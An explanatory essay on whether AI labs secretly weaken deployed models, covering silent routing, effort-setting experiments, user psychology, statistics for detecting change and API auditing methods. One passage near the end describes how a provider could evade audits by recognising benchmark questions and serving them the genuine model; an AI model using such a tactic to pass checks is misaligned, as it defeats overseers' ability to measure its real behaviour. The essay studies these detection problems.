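Identifying the active model only when users ask is much less useful than a notice, because people have to suspect a switch before they think of asking. Even asking may not work. If the system routes each message separately, a neutral question about the active model may go back to GPT-4o, although a different model wrote the answer the user was wondering about. Turley did not say in his statement how ChatGPT would handle this.

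The Decoder noted that OpenAI's September announcement presented routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", whereas Turley described it as covering any sensitive or emotional topic. Users could not turn the routing off, according to DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

Whether quality fell depends on what users wanted. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, but others complained that OpenAI was treating adults like children and making the service worse. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could reasonably find a careful reply from GPT-5 worse.

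OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model made responses that fell short of OpenAI's "desired behavior" 65% to 80% less frequent. Because the update was to the default model, the figure does not measure the effect of the router. It measures how well answers met OpenAI's aims, which were not necessarily the user's.

Users were therefore right that another model was answering some of their messages. There is less reason to suspect that OpenAI did this to save money, because a reasoning model generally needs more computation per answer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI had announced a safety purpose weeks earlier. The case also makes de6u99er's theory about Opus more plausible, because it shows that a lab's safety system can redirect requests without notifying users. It is not evidence that Anthropic did the same with Opus.

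### A "high" setting that became "10"

In August 2026, a developer noticed that Claude Code reported "high" effort as "10". The developer took this to mean 10 out of 100 and concluded that Anthropic had drastically reduced the model's effort. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied that the scale did not run to 100 and that performance was unaffected.

The developer's reading was understandable. In April, Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, had said medium effort was 85 and told people who wanted more thinking to choose high. Anyone who remembered this would expect high to be above 85, so a value of 10 looked like a huge cut.

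On August 23, BriefTea's *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was apparently running an A/B experiment, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. It said the change affected recent versions of Claude Code but not older ones, and did not apply to the model Opus 5. It then stated as fact, without the earlier uncertainty, that "high" now performed like the old "low" for some users. BriefTea labeled the item "Verified against the source", but a summary can match its source even if the source never measured performance.

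The developer had seen the number 10, but the conclusion drawn from it assumed that the scale still ran to 100 and that a lower number meant less work. On the old scale, 10 would have been a severe cut, but if Anthropic had introduced a new scale, 10 could produce as much work as the old value for high. Shihipar was in a position to know which was true, but users could not see the scale, the list of accounts in the experiment or any results behind his assurance about performance.

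Users could have tried some tasks themselves, but short ones would probably not have shown whether the model had changed. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) tested one model on a small programming job and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, running each three times at each effort level (low, medium and high). All 18 runs got full marks. *Low-effort-first reasoning* (Workloft, 2026) describes a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 tasks, in which the model passed 94.1% at every level. So a user could be switched from high to low effort without getting more wrong answers on work like this.

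The amount of work did change. In Saxton's programming test, high effort took about 50% longer than low effort, and in Workloft's test, low effort cost 43% less. Comparing time and tokens before and after the August change would therefore have given users better evidence than comparing only the answers. Neither test covered long jobs, and Saxton notes that published benchmarks show gains from more effort on those. A programmer working on a large project could have been worse off even if every quick test looked normal.

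Workloft also cites a paper that calls reasoning effort a "credence good", the economists' term for something whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after they use it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. Someone who pays for high effort and gets a correct answer usually can't tell whether low effort would have been enough, or whether the model worked at the level they chose.

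### Is a system card a way of telling users?

Publishing a policy and notifying a user are different things, and a lab can do either without the other. The cases differ in both respects:

| Type of change | Example | Published in a document? | Notice in the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed test | Effort experiment, August 2026 | Not before users noticed it | No explanation of the new number |
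| Disclosed but invisible limit | First version of Fable's limit on AI development | Yes, in the system card | None |
| Visible fallback | The version that replaced it | Yes | Yes, at every switch |
| Accidental fault | Claude Code's idle-session bug | Only after Anthropic had found it | None |

OpenAI's router does not fit neatly into any of these. OpenAI had announced the general plan, but it tested the router on a wider range of conversations than users had reason to expect and named the model only when users asked.

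Anthropic has a good claim to credit for the system card, because it volunteered information that outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering from Fable's answers. The disclosure allowed critics to object on the day of the release, and the policy changed as a result. Labs may publish less next time if they learn that candor mainly brings outrage.

But few customers read a 319-page system card before using a model. The launch announcement had a section on Anthropic's new safeguards, but the hidden limit appeared only in the system card, as The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out. Even someone who had read every page could not have known which answers the limit affected. An engineer might have spent days building on a deliberately weakened answer, when a notice would have let them take the question to another model immediately.

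The system card therefore disclosed the policy to the public, which can help customers decide whether to buy the product, but users were not notified when Anthropic was applying it to them. Like people affected by an accidental fault, they had to guess whether the worse answers they got were intentional.

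## Why can an unchanged model seem to get worse?

An unchanged model can seem to get worse when its users come to expect more of it, give it harder tasks, or get worse outputs by chance. Harder tasks do lead to worse results, so those users are mistaken only in blaming a change in the model. If users' expectations have risen, the results may be as good as before. Of these explanations, researchers have mostly studied expectations, usually by telling people something untrue about a system and observing how they rate it.

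### A model's reputation

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model's reputation doesn't match its ability. The researchers recruited 162 US workers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of them one of three GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, or one of three Claude models of different strengths. Each participant first read a page that named a model, gave its release year, and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity against others from the same company. A third of the participants read about the model they were about to use. Another third, whom the researchers call "oversold", read about a stronger model than the one they got, and the rest, the "undersold", read about a weaker one.

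Everyone then used the model for three tasks: to try to reproduce a picture, to write a message to a recruiter, and to make up funny phrases from sets of initials such as YOLD. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a scale of 1 to 5 and its intelligence on a scale of 1 to 7. GPT-5 graded the finished work.

The page affected ratings before anyone had typed a prompt. On average, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence 5.46, and the undersold group rated theirs 4.79. Their usefulness ratings were closer, at 4.21 and 3.96. Using the model narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The quality of people's work depended on which model they used, with no detectable effect from what they had read. People who often used chatbots were as easily influenced as everyone else.

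The researchers also examined why some people's ratings of the model changed during the session. Ratings rose when the model exceeded people's expectations and fell when it disappointed them. Meeting expectations better by one standard deviation was associated with a change in ratings that was 0.47 standard deviations higher for usefulness and 0.50 higher for intelligence. For a one standard deviation increase in the quality of the work, the figures were −0.01 and 0.11, neither statistically significant. People who had become more confident about doing the tasks with the model also rated it more favorably.

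The link with expectations is less surprising than it looks, because asking people whether a model met their expectations is almost the same as comparing their ratings before and after they used it. Even so, the answers accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how ratings changed. Noisy grades may partly explain the lack of a link with quality. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better. These results are too weak to support Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

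The oversold and undersold groups also wrote different kinds of prompts, mainly when making up phrases from initials. The oversold group sent more messages, closer together, while the undersold group wrote longer ones that more often built on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the page, but differences between the models could also explain it. Nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so the oversold group had weaker models on average and may have been impatient partly because those models wrote bad jokes.

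The experiment showed that people can rate the same model differently because of what they have read about it. It lasted one session, so it can't show whether a model's reputation still affects ratings after months of daily use. The researchers did not ask participants what they already thought of the named models or tell them that a company had secretly weakened the one they were using. The experiment also doesn't show whether a rumor of nerfing would have the same effect on an experienced programmer.

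High expectations can also raise or lower ratings. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (2026) reports two experiments in which people rated equally good suggestions more favorably when they expected more of them. Judgments were more distorted when performance was further from what people had expected. An exaggerated launch announcement could therefore improve a model's ratings on the first day and still lead to complaints a few weeks later, when users have seen more of what it can't do.

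### Systems that did nothing

Placebo experiments test the effect of expectations more directly, because the system that people are rating does not exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to their stress levels. In fact, nothing adjusted the puzzles. In the second of two experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with its help and 21 without, but solved about 24 both times. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher on the puzzles they had done with the supposed AI.

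The first experiment, which put 255 people into separate groups, had a weaker result. The story about the webcam did not significantly raise expectations, but a story about a simpler system that responded to mistakes did. Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants noticed when an easy puzzle followed a mistake, took it as a sign that the system was working, and paid less attention when this didn't happen. A programmer who believes that a lab throttles its model at busy hours could find support for that belief in the same way, by noticing bad answers at 10 a.m. and overlooking good ones.

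If people think an imaginary AI has helped them, they might also think an imaginary downgrade has harmed them. In medicine, harm that comes from expecting harm is called a nocebo effect. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect by having 64 people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They told about half of the participants that an AI would adjust the pace of the task, and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with the AI than without it, as did those who had read a flattering description. Both groups were also about 7 milliseconds faster when they thought the AI was on.

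The researchers then repeated the unflattering description online with 90 people. About half had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing, so they must have understood it. Even this group expected to be faster and to do somewhat better overall with the AI, although they no longer expected to get more letters right. A study described by MIT News had a similar result for beliefs about motive. People talked to the same chatbot after hearing different things about its intentions, and fewer than half of those who heard it was manipulative believed that it was.

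These results are evidence against the idea that a rumor alone can make people think a model has become worse, but they don't show that such rumors have no effect on power users. Only 27 of the 64 people in the letter experiment fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task, and none had used it before. People who believe that Claude has been nerfed have usually had some bad answers already, and have often heard the theory from programmers they respect.

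Placebo effects may also explain part of the relief that some users feel after changing a setting. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, even if the controls didn't work. When the feed did something unexpected, users often blamed themselves. But *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy et al., 2025) found a much smaller effect on satisfaction in an experiment that showed Twitter feeds to 762 people. Some had a slider that was supposed to filter posts by popularity but actually shuffled them. Having a control raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the original study. Fewer than a third of those with a slider used it, and the benefit seemed limited to those who did.

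Claude Code's effort setting changes how much work the model does, so it isn't a placebo. When richardjennings set it to maximum, he stopped having terrible sessions, and the setting may well have been the reason. But he also expected it to help, and Hsu and colleagues' result suggests that such an expectation can have a small effect of its own.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 without their names

Hiding the names of two models can keep their reputations out of a comparison. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold and robotic. The models were different, but a blind comparison can show how much of the preference for GPT-4o remains when people don't know which model wrote each response.

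Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI labs, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 personal conversations, for example by asking for advice or venting about a bad day. The evaluators saw answers from both models under random labels. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and had no preference in the other 9%. Surge AI called this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time if people liked the models equally.

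The complaints could have been real despite the near-even split. Evaluators marked GPT-4o down for flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%, and some of them missed the warmth that others found excessive. A change that annoys half of a model's users will produce many sincere complaints, even if it pleases the other half. The evaluators were also starting new conversations, whereas some of the protesters had confided in GPT-4o for months.

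An anonymous developer also set up a website where anyone could compare GPT-5 and GPT-4o blind. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because people chose whether to post. Individual results were also unreliable, since someone with no preference who does ten rounds will favor one model by at least seven to three about a third of the time. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting so that voters couldn't recognize them by their layout. This made the test fairer, but it may have removed some of the style that GPT-4o's admirers missed.

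People can also dislike answers that took more reasoning. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which ranks models by users' choices between answers, the reasoning version of GPT-5 came 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, with scores adjusted for style. The version designed for chat tied for first. GPT-4o was not in the ranking, and Scale AI's report does not say whether voters could see the models' names. Still, the throttling theory would lead users to expect higher effort to rank higher. A user who dislikes a model's answers can't conclude that the lab has cut the model's reasoning.

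### Harder work for the same model

A programmer who has just started using a model often gives it easy tasks first, then harder ones if it does well. Suppose the model fails at 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. In the first month, the programmer gives it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and it fails at 12 of the 100. By the fourth month, the programmer trusts it enough to give it 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and it fails at 26. Failures have more than doubled, although the model is just as good at each kind of task as before.

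The same task can become harder as a project grows. In a new program with three files, the model can read everything before it changes anything. After a few months there may be 300 files, some of which depend on others in ways nobody has written down. Adding a button may now mean following conventions from one file, avoiding an old workaround in another and updating a test in a third. The harness can't fit the whole project into a request, so the model is more likely to miss something the change depends on. The programmer will probably remember that the model used to add buttons without trouble.

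Conversations also get longer, which OpenAI found was hurting results in Codex. Standing instructions can pile up until they contradict each other. Some people, like benvanik, also start running many more sessions at once.

In all these cases, a user who reports worse results is right. The lab may also be right when it replies that its model hasn't changed, but the user may think it is lying because the reply seems to contradict what they see on their screen.

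### A lucky first week

A model can seem to get worse by chance, even if the work stays the same. Suppose 1,000 programmers start using a model that completes 80% of their tasks, and each gives it 20 tasks a week. On average, it will complete 16. For about 69 of the programmers, it will complete 19 or 20 in the first week. Their average in the second week will still be 16, and about 65 of them will see the model do worse than in the first.

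Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very good result is usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. Likewise, a better result tends to follow a very bad one. In the first week, the model will complete 13 tasks or fewer for about 87 of the 1,000 programmers, and most of those 87 would see it improve if they kept using it. But some will switch to another product. The people who become heavy users will therefore include a disproportionate number who had a lucky start, and those people will notice a decline.

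Regression to the mean also makes remedies look more effective than they are. People tend to change a setting, rewrite their instructions or open a new session after an unusually bad day, and the next day is likely to be better whatever they do. If they do nothing, they may decide that the lab has quietly fixed the model. However, regression to the mean can't explain why a model that has done well for six months then does badly for three weeks.

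### Getting used to a model, and misremembering it

Axios reported a theory that some people thought Claude was getting worse in spring 2026 because they had grown used to it. As people get used to a model, they expect more of it and notice its flaws more, which Axios calls habituation. A programmer who was amazed in January that a model could write a working program may take this for granted by April and complain that the code is untidy. Trying a stronger model could also make the old one seem worse when the programmer goes back to it.

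People are likely to remember the afternoon when a model found a bug they had spent days looking for, and to forget the routine failures of the same week. If they then compare today's ordinary answers with the best ones they remember, the model will seem to have declined even if it hasn't changed. Online discussions are selective too, since people whose model worked normally today have little reason to post.

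A user who has saved old answers can check for both effects by rereading them. If the old answers look no better than today's, the user's standards or memory have probably changed. The check is rough because people tend to save the answers that impressed them.

After a popular launch, thousands of programmers may try the new model in the same week. Those who get lucky with their first results adopt it, and a month later they are giving it harder work and are no longer impressed. Many of them could then complain at about the same time, even if the lab has changed nothing. This might be one reason users so often suspect that labs weaken a model some weeks after releasing it.

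### The same effects during real faults

These explanations are not enough to dismiss a particular complaint. People get used to models, forget old failures and give trusted tools harder work even when a product really has become worse. The habituation theory that Axios reported, for example, concerned weeks in which Anthropic's own changes had made Claude Code worse.

A real fault also occurred during the protests about GPT-5. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher", which chooses the model for each question, had been broken for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Surge AI's blind test could not have detected this, because it sent prompts directly to the two models through the API. People who called GPT-5 stupid on its first day may have been attached to GPT-4o, but they may also have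 been getting answers from the wrong model.

Some symptoms, such as Thai characters appearing in an English sentence, are also hard to explain psychologically. A vague feeling that a model has become "dumber" is much weaker evidence of a fault, since any of these effects, including habituation, could produce it.

High expectations can even hide a real decline. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had a better model rated it more highly, so users who trust a lab may keep rating its product highly for a while after it gets worse. A lab that relies on those ratings may find the fault later than it would with more suspicious users.

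## What would show that a model has changed?

A user whose results have worsened can check whether the model is the cause by giving it the same tasks again and grading the answers by the same rule. This rules out harder tasks and rising expectations as explanations, but the score can still drop by chance. Ruling out chance often takes more tasks than one person can collect.

### How many tasks are enough?

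Suppose a model used to complete 70% of a programmer's tasks, and the programmer suspects that the rate has fallen. Two batches of results will differ a little even if the model hasn't changed, so the programmer has to decide how large a gap counts. Statisticians usually choose a threshold that an unchanged model would cross only 5% of the time, and collect enough results for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the old and new success rates are p₁ and p₂, each period needs roughly this many tasks:

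n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the 5% and the 80%. Because the formula squares the gap, small falls are very expensive to detect.

| Success rate falls from 70% to | Tasks needed in each period | Working days at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | about 3,750 | 188 |
| 65% | about 1,370 | 69 |
| 60% | about 350 | 18 |
| 55% | about 160 | 8 |

To detect a three-point fall, the programmer would need about nine months of results before it and nine months after. A power user can therefore confirm a severe decline within a few weeks but has almost no chance of confirming a slight one. A lab has enough traffic to detect either, if it has a reliable way to grade the answers.

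Using the same tasks in both periods makes a change much easier to detect. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test from 1947 that counts only the flips, the tasks that went from success to failure or the other way. If the model is as good as before, flips in both directions should be equally common, like heads and tails. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 65 go from success to failure and 35 from failure to success. The success rate has fallen by only three points, but a fair coin would come up heads 65 or more times in 100 tosses less than 0.2% of the time. With flips at that rate, about 870 tasks, each run once in each period, would be enough to detect the fall.

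Kübler and colleagues at Amazon also measured how many results flip when the model hasn't changed. They ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with identical settings, and 1.3% of the results flipped. When the hardware or serving software differed, up to 2.8% flipped, because tiny rounding errors depend on the machine and on what else it is processing. The overall score hardly changed.

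Their results also bear on the theory that labs save money by rounding the weights. Storing the weights at 4 bits lowered the small Llama model's score by 1.7 points, a clear decline. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of the results but had no detectable effect on the score. A user comparing old and new answers from that version could easily mistake the many differences for a decline. The larger Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 57% to 18% at 4 bits, but Kübler and colleagues traced this to an apparent bug in the serving software, since the same rounded weights did much better in another program.

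### What a surge of complaints shows

With enough users, some will have very unlikely runs of bad luck. Suppose 100,000 people each give an unchanged model 20 tasks in a week, and it has an 80% chance of completing each task. The average user will see four failures, but about 260 people will see ten or more. Each of them can truthfully report that the model suddenly failed at least half their tasks, and can calculate that an unchanged model would do this to a given user only about once in 385 weeks. If they all post on a forum, it will have 260 accounts of a decline that didn't happen. The real number could be higher, since one person's tasks tend to be similar and a model may do badly on all of them.

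Chance produces about the same number of unlucky users every week, so a sudden jump in complaints is better evidence of a change than the complaints themselves. Bayes' rule can estimate how strong that evidence is. Suppose a product has a regression, a fall in quality after a change, in 20 weeks out of 100. Complaints surge in 70% of those weeks, which makes 14 surges. They also surge in 30% of the 80 normal weeks, perhaps because of an outage or a rumor, which adds 24 more. Only 14 of the 38 surges, or about 37%, coincide with a real regression. A surge therefore nearly doubles the probability of a regression, from 20% to 37%, but a regression is still less likely than not.

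These rates are illustrative. If a post accusing the lab of nerfing the model had just gone viral, complaints might surge in 60% of normal weeks, and the probability that the model had changed would be only 23%.

A controlled test can be much more informative. Suppose somebody runs one in response to the surge, with the error rates described above. If the test detects a fall, the probability of a regression rises from 37% to about 90%. If it doesn't, the probability drops to about 11%.

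### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A test with plenty of tasks can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. The paper compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

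Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version labeled nearly all of them prime, while the June version labeled nearly all of them not prime. Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it listed the possible divisors and then wrote that none of them worked, without doing the division. They distinguished a model's capability (what it is able to do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a given prompt), and concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability.

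Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor had found all the versions equally bad, probably because their test excluded composites with any factor below 30, such as even numbers. If half the numbers in the new test were prime and the March version still recognized 97.6% of those, it must have been right about roughly 70% of the composites, so it could apparently spot many easy ones. The June version was worse at this task with this prompt, perhaps because it no longer worked step by step when told to. Its average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to about four.

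The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. In another test, they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of acceptable answers fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, partly because the June version capitalized the word. That change would have caused a real problem for a developer whose software expected lower-case letters, though somebody reading the answer on a screen would not have noticed it.

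The comparison showed that two dated versions behaved differently, which OpenAI had never denied. It could not show that the company had secretly changed either one. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Zaharia confirmed that his team was not suggesting OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* still presented the prime-number result as a "complete reversal in apparent accuracy", which readers who already suspected OpenAI could easily take as confirmation.

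### The winter break theory

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times. He told it that it was May in half of the requests and December in the other half. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. If the date made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in four million experiments.

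besthub.dev's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt to repeat the test with 80 answers for each month, which found no significant difference. People often cite this failure as a refutation, but the second test was too small to be one. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters between answers. With 80 answers per month, a real effect of the size he reported would be significant only about 56% of the time.

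The theory had bigger problems than the replication. Lynch used a single prompt and measured the length of the answers, but a shorter program may be just as good. According to besthub.dev, the complaints began after an OpenAI event on November 6, so December can't have started them. And if Lynch was right, the model had not changed, because he got both sets of answers from the same model by altering one line of its instructions. OpenAI, quoted in Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, acknowledged the complaints, wrote that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" and said it was looking into a fix, but did not name a cause.

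### Asking the same questions every day

Both tests compared two conditions at a single point in time. To find out whether a service changes from week to week, someone has to test it repeatedly. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) do this with *GardenBench*, a set of about 105 small tasks such as decoding a word, naming a bird from a picture or reading a transit map. A program sends the tasks to 16 models, daily for some and less often for the more expensive ones, and publishes the scores. A full run costs less than $50.

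Testing a model with the same questions each time matters because users' own questions change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the test period. The older the prompts, the more often the models trained on them lost. A lab that relies on live traffic can therefore mistake a change in prompts for a change in the model, as users can.

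From August 17 to August 31, 2026, GardenBench scores fluctuated from day to day, but no model showed a consistent trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues interpret the swings as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but chance could explain much of the movement. A model that gets about 70% of 105 questions right will vary by four or five points from one run to the next if its successes are independent. An earlier trial found a slight dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's score from July 26 to July 27, and OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had changed the model. The timing is suggestive, but a slight dip on so few questions would be unremarkable without the announcement.

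GardenBench is also unlikely to detect much of what power users complain about. It runs at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so it can't show whether a model is worse during the American working day. It tests models through their APIs and would have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. It counts an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes, which can make a slow service look like a less capable model. Its tasks are also short, whereas *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, even when the tasks were no harder. The replies remained coherent and became more alike as the model failed, so a monitor that checked only for coherence and consistency would have missed the problem.

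Cost is another obstacle. DailyBench, an independent tracker that tested five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Some researchers track the form of answers instead of their quality. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) measured the length of answers from 40 models that were supposed to stay the same, and found it stable in only eight. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month, and answers from Claude 3 Opus about 3% shorter. The trend is adjusted for the length of users' prompts, but not for every change in what they asked about, so the cause may not have been a change in the weights. The steepest decline, 23% a month, was for chatglm-6b, a small model whose weights are public. A change in length can be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that a model has become worse.

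### Comparing answers and probabilities

Other methods test whether two services, or one service at two times, behave identically, and they don't require a list of correct answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Model Equality Testing, in which an auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both services many times and compares the answers token by token. If answers from different services are less alike than answers from the same service, the services probably differ.

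This works well for checking resellers of model access, because the auditor can use the original model as a reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies a related test to 16 models and estimates what share of requests a reseller has sent to a substitute. A customer who buys Claude from Anthropic can compare it only with a record of its earlier answers, if somebody kept one.

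Comparing whole answers can also miss small changes, because random choices between tokens hide them. Chauvin and colleagues avoid this by sending the letter "x", asking for one token, and recording the probabilities of up to 20 candidates for that token. These probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so they average them over many requests in each of two groups and measure the gap between the averages. They then repeatedly shuffle the requests between the groups to estimate how often chance produces a gap that large.

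In laboratory tests, this method could often detect when a model had been trained on a single extra example. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services, which counts against the theory that OpenAI was secretly replacing the weights of those versions. But they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. The result also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, where OpenAI can change the instructions and routing separately. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes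 regularly.

The method requires a service that reveals its probabilities, and only 23% of those reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, so the study offers no evidence about Claude. The study was also poorly suited to detecting throttling because it compared each 24-hour period with the next. If a lab weakened its model every afternoon, both periods would include a weak afternoon and look the same. A detected change also may not matter to anyone. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the service had made a superficial change to how it converted numbers into text.

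*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the probabilities. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. A very low temperature makes even a slight lead much larger. At a temperature of 0.01, for example, probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5% become about 88% and 12%. So if a prompt used to produce both tokens and now produces only one, something in the system has probably changed.

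They monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The method can therefore detect a real substitution, but the causes of the other seven changes remain uncertain. The researchers limited the study to inexpensive services, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was hidden too. Most of the models that power users argue about are expensive, and many hide their reasoning.

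A provider could also try to hide a change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, consider providers that substitute a weaker model for only some requests, or that recognize benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that public benchmarks can't reveal whether a lab has weakened a model, because their questions are easy to recognize. GardenBench keeps its questions secret, but a provider that receives the same ones at the same hour every night could learn to recognize them too. There is no evidence that any lab does this, and getting caught would be far more damaging than admitting to a change.

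Labs' own comparisons can also be hard to interpret when they omit test settings. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported a score of 58.7% on a set of scientific tasks, up from 29.0% for Opus 5. Maier notes that the announcement listed maximum effort as the test setting but didn't specify the effort level for the Opus 5 results. If Anthropic had tested Opus 5 at a lower level, part of the gain would come from the setting. Maier has no evidence that it did. Even if the settings matched, a table of launch results couldn't show whether Opus 5 had changed since its own release.

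A power user can avoid several of these problems with a private test made up of real tasks, each saved with the project files as they were at the time. The user would run the tasks in the product they normally use, record the version and effort level, repeat each task several times, and have someone grade the answers without knowing their dates. Few people do this before they suspect a decline, and by then it is too late to collect the earlier answers needed for comparison.

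### Testing a cause

Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that something has changed. To find out why, someone has to change the suspected cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the problem goes away. Researchers call this a counterfactual experiment.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that runs such experiments automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

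`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min`

Here `random` is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and `floor` rounds down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9.

A user might say that the model was being lazy or couldn't do arithmetic. Another explanation is that the input names "max" and "min" misled it, because they suggest the limits of a range. Only this explanation predicts that changing the names should prevent the error, even though the arithmetic is the same. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

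That result could mean that any new names would have helped, so the system tried others. "Upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, still caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Together, these results are strong evidence that the meaning of the names caused the error. They don't show how the names affected the calculations inside Gemma, or what in its training made it vulnerable.

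Thirty attempts are enough here because the effect is large. If renaming had reduced the errors only from 26 to 23, chance would have been a reasonable explanation. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behavior only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points. They also warn that many of the written explanations their system produces are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured results instead.

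The same reasoning applies to theories about nerfing. A programmer who thinks that a low effort setting is making Claude careless can run one task 30 times at each effort level. If conflicting instructions are the cause, removing one of them should help. Both experiments change something the user controls. Nobody outside the lab can turn off a suspected routing rule or restore last month's serving software, so an outsider who has ruled out every local cause still can't tell which of the remaining ones is responsible. The lab can run those experiments, as Anthropic did when it removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time.

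## How do users' beliefs enter the feedback that labs train on?

A lab needs users to show it which answers people like. Some of those users think the lab has secretly weakened the model. Their belief can affect a later model only if it changes feedback that the lab trains on, and labs treat a thumbs-down, a bug report and a canceled subscription quite differently.

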